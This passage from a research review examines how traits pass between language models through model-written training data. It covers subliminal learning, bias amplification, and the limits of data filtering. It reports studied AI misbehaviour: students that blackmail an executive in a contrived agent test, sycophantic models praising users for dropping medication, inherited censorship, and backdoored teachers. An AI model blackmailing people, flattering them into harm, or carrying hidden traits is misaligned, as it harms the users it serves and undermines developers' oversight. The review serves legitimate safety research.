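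This is good evidence that training left something owl-related in the student's weights. It is weaker evidence about the student's state when it doesn't mention owls, because the researchers measured the difference with the default prompt present, when the student did mention them. The push was also very strong, 93% as long as the average activation at that layer. At half that strength, mentions fell to between 5% and 8%. In the log-odds example, a student with 27% of the teacher's shift would name an owl only about 3% of the time. A preference that weak would explain the student's silence without any special mechanism.

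### How typical the three chains are

Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced a lot of usable data, so the results show what happens to traits that survive the first step, but not how likely a trait is to survive it. All eight teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share produced only 444 usable examples, and its students barely acquired the preference for owls. When the researchers cut the data from a more productive teacher to 444 examples, its student's rate of owl answers fell from 37% to 4% on an older set of questions, where the base model scored 2.5%.

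A teacher with a stronger habit can pass on less of it. In two variants with larger adapters, the teachers wrote about owls in 83% and 72% of their replies to the number task. The filter deleted most of those replies, and the students mentioned owls in 1.7% and 0% of their answers.

The main experiment also used only one harmless trait, one seven-billion-parameter model and one type of adapter, a low-rank correction to the attention layers. The strength of subliminal learning depends heavily on such choices, so the exponent of 0.11 probably doesn't apply to other settings. The finding that a hidden preference can last for ten generations is better supported, because it held in all three chains and in neither control.

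### Traits that show in the text

In many synthetic datasets, nobody removes the answers that openly show a trait. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied chains of this kind. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They gave models one of seven traits:

- *bliss*, a mystical and effusive tone
- *lucky*, a superstitious optimism
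- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- misalignment, which they induced with examples of reckless financial advice
- pessimism about NVIDIA's shares

A first model learned the trait from a small set of examples and then answered everyday questions about work, health and relationships. In the restarted chains, a fresh copy of the original model trained on those answers. GPT-4o-mini scored every generation from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the first model's in any round from the fourth onwards.

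With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, Qwen3-4B's bliss score stayed roughly level. In other runs it persisted for at least 20 generations, again without growing. Theory predicts this for a visible trait when there is plenty of data.

With only a few dozen answers, the outcome depended heavily on small details. The lucky trait grew in a chain whose first model had trained on 24 examples, but fell to almost nothing by the sixth round in a chain whose first model had trained on 26. Chance probably explains much of this, since a batch of 30 answers can easily be more superstitious than the model's answers usually are.

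Roe and colleagues then repeated the cases in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. When they kept the same first model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which were for hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in one of 170 runs. This second result offers only limited reassurance, because many of the retrained models never acquired hopelessness and so had nothing to amplify. Two additional examples could take the first model from barely showing that trait to showing it strongly.

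The results were similar when models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, a setup that imitates pretraining on web text at a small scale. A trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. In the clearest cases, each generation trained on just 30 documents. With 50 documents, the trait held steady or faded.

When a trait grew, it usually damaged the text. Models with the lucky trait ended up writing little except emojis, and models with the hopeless trait repeated that they were sorry. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard, since people would notice such a model and stop using it. Sycophancy, described in their appendix, is an important exception. Where it grew, the answers were formulaic but still fluent, and the models praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Users might also reward sycophancy.

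### When every round pushes the same way

Starting from the predecessor's weights did not by itself make traits grow. For hopelessness, continued fine-tuning produced much the same mix of growth and collapse as restarting. A continued chain trained on documents showed no significant growth. This makes sense because a model that trains on its own answers is learning to behave as it already does, so its weights keep the trait but nothing in the data should strengthen it.

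Preference training can make traits grow over generations. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), as Ren and colleagues had in their experiment on answer length. In every round, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. When each round continued training the latest model, the lucky and bliss traits grew reliably and sometimes reached an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, traits almost never grew.

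A rough calculation shows why restarting matters so much here. Let Lⱼ be the amount by which the trait's log-odds in round j exceed the original model's, and suppose one round of DPO shifts a model by a fraction s of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. That difference is Lⱼ₋₁, since the rejected answers come from the original model. Then

- continued chain: Lⱼ = Lⱼ₋₁ + s Lⱼ₋₁ = (1 + s) Lⱼ₋₁
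- restarted chain: Lⱼ = s Lⱼ₋₁

With s = 0.5, five rounds multiply the trait's log-odds advantage by 7.6 in the continued chain and shrink it to 3% of its starting value in the restarted one. A restarted chain can amplify the trait only if s is greater than 1, which means that training overshoots the difference it learns from. Large datasets and high learning rates make this more likely. Among restarted DPO runs, Roe and colleagues saw growth only in those that combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate. That growth stopped after the second round, which this simple formula doesn't explain.

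DPO also did less visible damage than the other methods. GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. A developer who checked only whether answers made sense could therefore miss the change.

The experiment assumes that a judge always prefers the newest model's answers to the original's, and so favours the trait every time. Roe and colleagues justify this by suggesting that users' tastes may drift towards what their models already do. The lucky trait still grew when they took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead. But they collected no preferences from users, so their results show what a consistent preference would do in a continued chain, not how often developers' real data contain one.

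### Biases that the base model already has

Most base models don't favor mystical language, so restarting each generation from the base model works against a preference for it. But models learn social biases in pretraining, so those biases are part of the prior, and a restarted chain would return to them even if the first teacher had none. If the models behave as sampling learners, such a bias should settle at the base model's level rather than exceed it.

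Some experiments have found that bias grows over generations. Roe and colleagues describe an early example in which Ze Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political documents it had generated, and its political bias grew. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) examine the link between gender and occupation. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then trained it for five more rounds, each time on biographies that the previous round's model had written. The model either completed the opening words of a human biography or wrote a new one after reading three human examples.

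To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared how often it chose correctly for men and for women, then combined the differences into one number, the *equal-opportunity gap*. They also tracked MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The results for the continued chains were:

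| Round | Gap, completed openings | MMLU | Gap, new biographies | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. In the chain with completed openings, this is true of the first round, when the gap widened and MMLU scores hardly changed. After that, MMLU scores fell steeply as well. They also note that the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept falling. But they measured it on each round's own training data, so the drop shows only that the synthetic text was becoming easier to predict.

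In the chain with new biographies, the gap between men and women rose and then returned almost to its starting point. By then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, and its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The narrower gap is hardly a recovery, because a model can treat men and women more equally by getting worse for everyone.

Other measures of bias gave mixed results. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, preference for stereotypes showed no clear trend in either chain. On SOFA, another test of social bias, the score doubled in the chain with completed openings. So there is reasonable evidence that bias grew when the biographies were written by completing openings, but the evidence for the other method is doubtful.

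Proskurina and colleagues report that synthetic data also amplified the bias in restarted chains. This is harder to reconcile with a return to the prior, because the untouched base model had a gap of only 10.3. One possible cause is the sampling temperature of 0.9. A temperature below 1 makes common words more common and rare ones rarer at each generation, because it divides every log-odds by the temperature. Suppose a model continues a surgeon's biography with "she" 30% of the time and "he" otherwise. Even if each generation copied its training data perfectly, five rounds at 0.9 would reduce the share of "she" to 19%. Nobody has repeated the experiment at a temperature of 1 to test this explanation.

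The same caution applies to the restarted chains in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, which ran for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. The study scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. In a chain that began with ordinary text, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In another that began with artificially regular text, it started at 0.52, reached 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two chains finished close together, as one would expect if the influence of the starting text fades over generations. But both used a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least probable words, which could have led to similar scores whatever the base model's prior.

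### Changes inside the model

Comparing a late generation with the first can also mislead, because any further training changes a model, whoever wrote the text. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore ran two continued chains side by side. Each generation trained on text written by the previous generation in one chain, and on the same amount of fresh human text in the other. They ran five generations with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, sampling at a temperature of 1 without cutting off rare words.

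Pythia's perplexity on unseen human text rose from 23 to about 30 even in the control chain, which trained on human text. In the synthetic chain it ended 2.13 times as high as in the control, and for Gemma the ratio was 1.46. Comparing the synthetic chain only with the first generation would have overstated the damage from synthetic text, because further training does some damage even when the text is human.

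Gupte and colleagues used the same design to study the models' internal features. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They took an autoencoder fitted to the original model and applied it unchanged to every later generation. In the synthetic chains, it described the activations less and less well compared with the control. In Gemma, this decline was hardly present in an early layer but severe in a late one. Retraining the autoencoder on each generation removed most of the mismatch.

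In Pythia, however, the repaired features were less useful individually. A classifier that could use all of them still recognised topics and professions about as well as in the control chain, but one limited to the single best feature did worse. The information was still there but had spread over more features, and an autoencoder can still describe the activations accurately when that happens. Gemma showed no lasting effect of this kind, and Gupte and colleagues trained each chain only once, so the finding may not be general.

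They didn't plant or measure any trait, but their results affect how researchers can track one. Vo and colleagues could use the same probe for ten generations partly because every model was a fresh copy of the same base. When each model is instead trained further from the previous one, the internal directions may shift, so a falling score on an old probe could mean the trait has faded or the probe no longer fits. A matched chain trained on human text would help estimate how much of the fall comes from further training alone.

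## Studies of production training data and their replication

In the experiments above, researchers planted a trait in a teacher and looked for it in the student. Developers usually start with a trait that nobody planted and want to know which training examples caused it. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a study of three such traits in the Gemini language models. The team published it as an informal post and called the results preliminary, but the study is valuable because few studies of inheritance start from the pipeline behind a commercial model.

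The team looked at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because of a result from the previous post in the same series. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Their scores were very similar on tests of choices in dilemmas, answers to harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming the result holds for other companies' models or future Gemini versions.

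Reinforcement learning could still matter over a whole lineage despite this similarity. If an earlier model picked up a habit in reinforcement learning and then wrote SFT answers for its successor, the habit would look like an effect of SFT in this comparison. The team sees a practical advantage in this, because a desirable behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher has it, for example through reinforcement learning.

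### Three traits that nobody planted

Google DeepMind measured the traits as follows:

- *Negative emotion*: a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. The score is the average intensity of negative emotion in its replies, from 0 to 10.
- *Date doubt*: the model summarises documents dated 2026, using a set of 800 prompts. The score is the share of rollouts in which it doubts, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year really is 2026.
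- *Blackmail*: in a modified version of a contrived test from Anthropic, the model works as a company's email agent and finds evidence of an executive's affair. The score is the share of rollouts in which it uses this as leverage.

Another language model does the rating in all three tests. Its mistakes matter less when the team compares students with each other, since it scores them all. Those mistakes could still distort the comparison if the rater reacts to a particular teacher's style, as the judges in the preference-leakage experiments did.

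The team calls the traits hereditary and says that Gemini has them after SFT while other models do not. The difference is probably less clear-cut. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader reports a quick test in which Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did. Some doubt is also reasonable for any model whose training text ends before 2026.

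### Seven explanations for why filtering fails

The team found that trying to remove a trait by deleting the SFT answers that show it and training again often works surprisingly poorly, and they listed seven possible reasons. Two of them draw on the *persona selection model*, the idea that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training selects the one that best fits the data. A model that learns this way is close to the Bayesian learner in the theory of iterated learning, with characters as the hypotheses.

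| Explanation | How the trait survives filtering | Would another teacher's answers to the same prompts remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild traces | The filter misses faint forms of the trait, and the student generalises to stronger ones | Yes |
| Subliminal learning | The answers carry a signal unrelated to their content | Yes |
| Persona known from pretraining | The data teach the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts other traits it associates with Gemini | Yes |
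| Persona inferred from the answers | The remaining answers still fit an assistant with the trait best | Yes |
| Gap in the prompts | No example covers the situation, so the model falls back on its prior | No |
| Harmful prompts | The choice of prompts skews the model, whoever answers them | No |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait | No |

The last column suggests an experiment in which a developer keeps the prompts but changes who answers them. Explanations based on the answers predict a different result from those based on the prompts or pretraining.

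### How post-training diffing works

The team calls its method *post-training diffing*. It needs two training pipelines with different base models, prompts and answers, only one of which produces the trait. Here, the pipeline with the traits was that of Gemini 3 Flash. The other was that of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. The method then moves from one pipeline to the other in steps:

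1. Train Gemini's base model on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's answers. If the trait is still there, either pretraining fixed it or the prompts leave a gap that Gemini's prior fills.
2. Train the same base model on the same prompts, but have a finished Gemini model write the answers. If the trait appears, it doesn't depend on Gemini's own prompts.
3. If the trait is absent with Olmo's answers and present with Gemini's, the answers are responsible. Mix the two sets of answers in various ways to find out which ones matter.

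The team hasn't run an experiment that keeps Gemini's own SFT prompts and replaces only the answers. The study therefore shows how training on Gemini's answers to prompts from another source affects a Gemini base model, and any conclusion about the production run is an inference from that.

*Training data attribution*, the usual way to trace a behaviour, estimates what would change if a few examples were missing. This works when a few examples cause the behaviour, but not when any large enough part of the data would produce it. It would also fail for the hypothetical Model C, because any one of three sources is enough to make that model say "see your doctor". Swapping answers lets researchers change a large part of the data without shrinking the training set or altering the mix of prompts.

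### Which traits followed the teacher's answers

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. The first set came from the Olmo data itself, where the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the other sets. The team then fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set separately.

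The student showed date doubt and blackmail when it trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on Olmo's. The base model and prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. Teachers that scored higher on either trait generally produced students that scored higher on it, including when the teachers were Kimi and GLM.

However, students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often. The team takes this as a sign that students don't simply copy their teachers' traits. One possible reason for the higher blackmail rates is that the finished teachers had been through further training that restrained them and the students had not, but nobody has tested this.

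Blackmail also requires a model to notice the opportunity. Its rate is the product of two others:

P(blackmail) = P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmails, given that it noticed).

The finished Olmo model almost never noticed the opportunity, so its clean record is weak evidence of restraint. The Gemini base model trained on Olmo's answers provides better evidence, because it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students but was the least likely to use it. The choice of answers therefore affected what the model did with the opportunity, not only whether it understood the emails.

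Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and the teacher's identity made no significant difference. Pretraining seems to contribute, because Olmo's base model scored significantly lower than Gemini's after training on the same data. The team suspects something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts, which may leave open how to react to criticism or include frustrating exchanges whose answers teach the wrong reaction. Olmo's prompts may also contain too few such exchanges for any teacher's answers to make a difference.

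The three traits did not appear and disappear together, which counts against the simplest persona explanation. Under that explanation, the data taught the student only that it was Gemini, and everything else followed from that.

The team then varied the share of prompts, chosen at random, that Gemini answered, and kept Olmo's answers for the rest. Date doubt rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to Gemini's share. Blackmail rose faster and less regularly. The team reads the gradual rise as mild evidence for a persona that more data strengthens, but it hardly favours that explanation, because the trait would also increase with Gemini's share if each of Gemini's answers contained a faint trace of it.

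### Why deleting prompts and replacing answers differ

Next, the team looked for the answers that mattered. A rating model marked prompts to which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer had a certain feature:

- a mention of a date (734 prompts)
- roleplay (540)
- a refusal (210)
- a refusal to a prompt from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training models to handle harmful requests (89)
- a mention that the model might be in a simulation (2,327)

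For most of these sets, the team either replaced one model's answers with the other's or deleted the prompts altogether. The date prompts gave the clearest result for date doubt:

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date doubt in the student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Present, almost as if nothing had been deleted |

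Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 roleplay prompts. In both cases, 5% to 7% of the answers determined whether the student had the trait, yet deleting exactly those prompts would have had almost no effect.

This looks paradoxical, but a small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose the student's reaction to a date is a weighted average of what its training examples suggest, where Gemini's answers count as 1 and Olmo's as 0. Suppose also that the date prompts have 90% of the weight because they resemble the test, and all the others share the remaining 10%. Then the three rows of the table become:

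- Gemini answers only the date prompts: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Gemini answers everything except the date prompts: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- the date prompts are gone, and Gemini answers the rest: (0.1 × 1) / 0.1 = 1

Deleting the date prompts gives the remaining examples all the weight, however little they had before. It removes the strongest evidence for date doubt but adds no evidence against it. Olmo's answers do add such evidence, because they show an assistant reading a date and continuing without doubting it. The same average also gives 0.3 if Gemini answers a random 30% of the prompts. That fits the smooth rise in date doubt but not the results for blackmail, which rose faster than Gemini's share.

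The calculation assumes that Gemini's answers on other subjects push the student towards doubting the date, which still needs explaining. The filter removed every prompt whose answers mentioned a date, sceptically or not, so the explanation isn't just that it missed some open expressions of doubt. The student's prior isn't a sufficient explanation either. Deleting the date prompts from the set with Olmo's answers also changed almost nothing, so a Gemini base model doesn't start doubting the date just because it has seen no examples with dates. The team can't tell whether the rest of Gemini's answers contain milder forms of the trait or fit a persona that includes it.

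The team suggests that Gemini passes on a readiness to roleplay, so a student that treats the contrived blackmail test as a story may play the blackmailer. This is plausible, but roleplay can't be the only explanation, because nearly every swap the team tried changed the blackmail rate, including the one that used Gemini's answers for the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data.

### Whether different initial weights rule out subliminal learning

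Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The early owl experiments suggested that transfer needs a shared base model. In the later Pythia experiments, however, a preference sometimes transferred between models with different bases, though usually weakly.

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of data also matters. Students trained on relatively few examples, such as lists of numbers, often acquired a preference related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a teacher that liked tigers might produce a student that liked lions. As the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 40,000, the number of animals that stood out from every alternative rose from two to 14 of 16. When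 a teacher had an "evil" system prompt, human raters judged 11.7% of its student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 38.0% after 40,000, compared with 3.3% for a control student.

Transfer was noisier when the teacher and student came from different model families, but Dong and colleagues still found trait-specific effects after subtracting those of a teacher without the trait. So different initial weights make subliminal learning weaker and harder to detect, but don't rule it out. An experiment with 10,000 prompts could also miss an effect that would show up in a full production dataset.

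The team's swaps are better evidence of whether the signal depends on content than the difference in initial weights. If the signal had nothing to do with content, it shouldn't matter which answers a developer replaces. The smooth curve for date doubt suggests that replacing a random 7% of Gemini's answers would have lowered the trait by roughly 7% of the gap between the two students, but replacing the 7% that mentioned dates removed the trait. Most of the effect must therefore depend on what the answers are about, though a content-free signal could still account for some of what remains after deletion.

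The experiments with filtered everyday answers suggested that ordinary prose may also carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) tested ordinary answers from teachers whose traits the researchers controlled. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its task, and another to avoid such risks. Both then answered questions in science and other technical subjects, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals.

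Students from three smaller model lines trained on the answers and then took ManagerBench, in which a model chooses between its operational goal and avoiding harm to people. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often in all three lines. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 58.7% and 31.0%.

Tang and Yen also tested whether divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would have written different words, matter in ordinary prose as they do in number lists. They excluded these positions, about 2% of the total, from training. As a control, they excluded the same number of randomly chosen positions.

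| Student | Gap with all positions | Gap without random positions | Gap without the positions where the teachers differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

The words at these positions were often ordinary ones such as "how", "rather" and "outcome", which no topic filter would flag. But a gap remained when another model rewrote the answers, which suggests that the signal isn't only in the exact choice of words.

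This is a controlled experiment with a planted trait, so it can't show how Gemini came to blackmail. It shows that a disposition about harming people can pass between models with different bases through correct answers to unrelated questions. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and Granite students of the two teachers hardly differed. Tests of whether students comply with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern for either teacher family.

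### Emotion in open models

In July 2026, Arthur Conmy published *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, a replication with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It is also an informal post. Conmy worked independently, with feedback from Josh Engels, who worked on the original study. In the emotion experiment, generating the teacher's answers cost about $3 and training a student cost about $30, so other groups can afford to check the results.

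Each teacher answered about 20,000 prompts that followed the distribution of Olmo's SFT prompts. A student from a different model family then trained on the answers with low-rank adaptation. Subliminal learning in the strict sense is unlikely between different families, but it remains possible for the reasons above.

The teacher for negative emotion was Gemma 3 27B, which is known for expressing despair when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. After training, the student, the base model of Qwen3.5-9B, expressed more negative emotion than a student of Llama 3.1 70B did, though in a much milder form than Gemma. Most of the difference between the two students came from replies that a rating model scored 1 or 2 out of 10.

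Filtering hardly helped. The student still averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale after the removal of 1,011 answers that a judge had flagged for any negative emotion. Conmy then removed all 1,988 answers that any of several judging passes had flagged. The average fell to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Nearly all the additional answers removed were borderline, so a stricter filter of the same kind would probably achieve little.

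The replication also tested one of the persona explanations, that Qwen had learned it was Gemma and behaved as it expected Gemma to behave. Conmy removed all answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names and trained a new student on the rest. This student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as gloomy.

Differences in the student models and scoring may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that negative emotion in Gemini doesn't follow the teacher. The prompts came from the same source, but Gemini's base model already tends towards negative emotion, which could hide a small contribution from the teacher, while Qwen's has a different prior. The scoring differed because Conmy's rater looked for the most negative remark in each reply. The safest conclusion is that a teacher can pass on some negative emotion through ordinary answers, but this probably isn't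 the main source of Gemini's.

### Blackmail in open models

Gemma 4 31B blackmailed in nearly every run of a version of Anthropic's test in which the model's assigned goal of serving American interests conflicts with its company's plans. Conmy first tried to pass this behavior on by training the base model of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's answers, but the trained model blackmailed in at most 1% of the 90 runs in each condition. In one run, it set aside emails about an affair as personal and instead sent a colleague a warning about strategy.

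An attempt with Llama-3.2-3B also failed, with one case in 30 runs, but this is weak evidence because the small model couldn't handle the scenario. In one test, nearly half of its outputs broke down into gibberish or stray formatting marks. The Qwen result is harder to explain because, although the model used the email tool unreliably, so did the student in which blackmail later appeared.

Perhaps behaviour tied to a rare situation passes less easily through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers had a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that made them refuse almost every request containing a certain trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of the rule, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. This is only an analogy for blackmail, which isn't a planted rule.

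The third student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that had already finished its training as an assistant. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs before training on Gemma's answers and in 116 of 450 afterwards:

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
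| The same, with a Qwen chat model's answers to those 844 prompts | 8.7% |

Deleting 4.2% of the prompts had no effect, but replacing the answers to them removed about four fifths of the increase. This closely matches the original result, with different models and more prompts. Engels told Conmy that the original team first noticed that one part of Olmo's data had a large effect and contained a lot of roleplay. A category found that way can seem to matter more than it does, so it is especially useful that the replication tested the same category on new models.

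Erosion of Nemotron's safety training explains at most a small part of the rise to 26%. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of training documents about agents, points out that fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training even when the data is entirely harmless. This could have happened here, since Nemotron had been safety-trained and Conmy used a high learning rate. But the run with replaced answers involved just as much fine-tuning and reached only 8.7%.

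The replication has a drawback that the original doesn't, because the only base models in Conmy's blackmail experiments didn't pick up the behaviour. It is therefore better evidence that deletion and replacement differ than that blackmail passes easily to a new base model.

### Denied facts about China

The teacher for the last trait was Qwen3.5-9B, which often refuses to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, or repeats state media's claims about them. In a test with 90 questions, it denied about 44% of the documented facts. Qwen's base model already had some of this tendency, so Conmy used the base model of Llama-3.2-3B as the student, which denied about 1% of the facts before training.

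A classifier found four answers among the 20,000 with content that was sensitive in China. After Conmy removed them, the student still denied about 35% of the facts. Models that answered honestly denied about 5%, so the increase is large even against that baseline. They are a fairer comparison than a base model without assistant training, which may not answer questions properly at all.

The filter had almost nothing to remove, so the trait must have come from answers about other subjects. Early results from follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente suggest that more general political content may be responsible. A teacher that defers to governments when it discusses tax or elections could teach a student to do the same with China. If so, the filter searched for the wrong subject, and the student learned the trait from mild traces in the data rather than from a hidden signal.

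Conmy then wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen answered these prompts, but the rate fell to around the honest baseline of 5% when Gemma 3 27B answered them honestly. These 660 examples, about 3% of the data, therefore affected the student's denials more than the other 20,000 did.

This is weaker evidence of a cure than it seems, because the prompts cover the same subject as the test, and training on a subject changes answers about it whatever else the student has inherited. If the student also learned to defer to governments in general, it may still do so on other subjects after training on honest answers about China. Conmy makes a similar point and compares such fixes to whack-a-mole.

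The American company CTGT has since reported the opposite result. It trained models on outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, another Chinese model, and found that they didn't always follow the censorship rules that purely Chinese models do, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* describes training OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on a finance task. The smaller model's score on a financial reasoning test rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, so it did learn from DeepSeek.

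The two results are compatible. GPT-OSS had finished its assistant training and already had its own way of answering political questions, whereas Llama's base model had to learn from Qwen how to answer as an assistant at all. Financial answers also give a student less to generalise from than 20,000 prompts on many subjects, and a commenter on CTGT's announcement asked whether this made the result self-evident. CTGT has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it released its prompts, controls and code, so others can repeat the test with broader data.

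### Traits that need no particular examples

All these studies deleted examples by subject or by visible signs of the trait. Better methods might find other examples that matter more. Rosser and Lee tested this with Olmo's public data in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Engels and Neel Nanda supervised the work, so it isn't independent of the Gemini study.

The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, politically liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They then ranked the training examples by how much each was likely to have contributed to each behaviour, using several methods. Some methods used a language model as a judge, and others used the network's activations or gradients.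 The researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, trained the model again, and compared the results with those from removing the same number at random.

For most behaviours, the methods did no better than chance. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of examples ranked highest for this phrasing did not make it rarer. The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

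The methods can work. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned, with 6,000 harmless ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data lowered this to 13.9%, and removing the half that the language-model judge ranked highest lowered it to zero. Filtering succeeds when a distinct group of examples causes the trait and the filter can identify that group. Filtering therefore performs best on planted traits, which is a reason for caution about filters tested only on such traits.

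Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning doesn't teach most of the seven behaviours but brings out an assistant persona that already has them. They offer two main pieces of evidence:

- Training only on programming problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, produced all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker.
- For some behaviours, the gap between the model before and after fine-tuning disappeared if its reasoning began with "Okay," or if the researchers counted only answers that a user could have used.

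If this is right, deletion fails because almost any examples of an assistant at work will bring out the persona. The explanation fits Gemini's doubt about the date and its blackmail less well, because the same base model acquired these traits from one teacher's answers but not from another's. The choice of teacher therefore mattered as well as the presence of an assistant.

Some of the evidence is fragile. To save money, Rosser and Lee used 1% of Olmo's data and low-rank adaptation, and about half of their model's answers were usable, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. They also found that stripping all bold formatting from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers with bold text, which is surprising because editing the answers should work more like replacement than deletion. A reader who tried a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right examples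 does reduce bold text in the model's answers, and also measured far more bold text before fine-tuning than Rosser and Lee had.

The persona may partly come from *mid-training*, an intermediate stage that Olmo's "base" model had already gone through. Its 100 billion tokens covered mathematics, code, instructions and step-by-step reasoning, and included a dataset that Olmo's developers later reused for SFT. When Rosser and Lee started from a version without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the remark about valid feelings. Much of the reasoning text in such a mixture comes from earlier models, so a base model may also have inherited part of what looks like its own prior. If so, a developer who filters only the SFT data would miss this earlier source.

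## Training trials that pass on wanted traits

Gemini's faults survived filtering because so much of the teacher's text supported them. A good disposition might survive for the same reason, so a developer could establish it in one model and pass it on by training the next model on the first one's answers.

### From a list of traits to training data

In June 2026, the team that had traced Gemini's faults described an attempt to do this in Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. It began with a short list of traits for Gemini 3 Flash. One was "appropriate agency", which includes asking for clarification when a request is unclear. The team turned the list into two kinds of training data:

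- *Synthetic documents*, such as Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers, describe a world in which Gemini has the traits. The model trains on them before supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
- *Synthetic chats* show an assistant acting on the traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro invents a situation in which a trait matters and answers with the trait in its system prompt. In a separate conversation, it then revises the answer to fit the trait better without making a show of it. The student trains on the result without the system prompt.

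The chats use the same design as the owl experiments with a prompted teacher, except that here the researchers want the trait to show in the answers.

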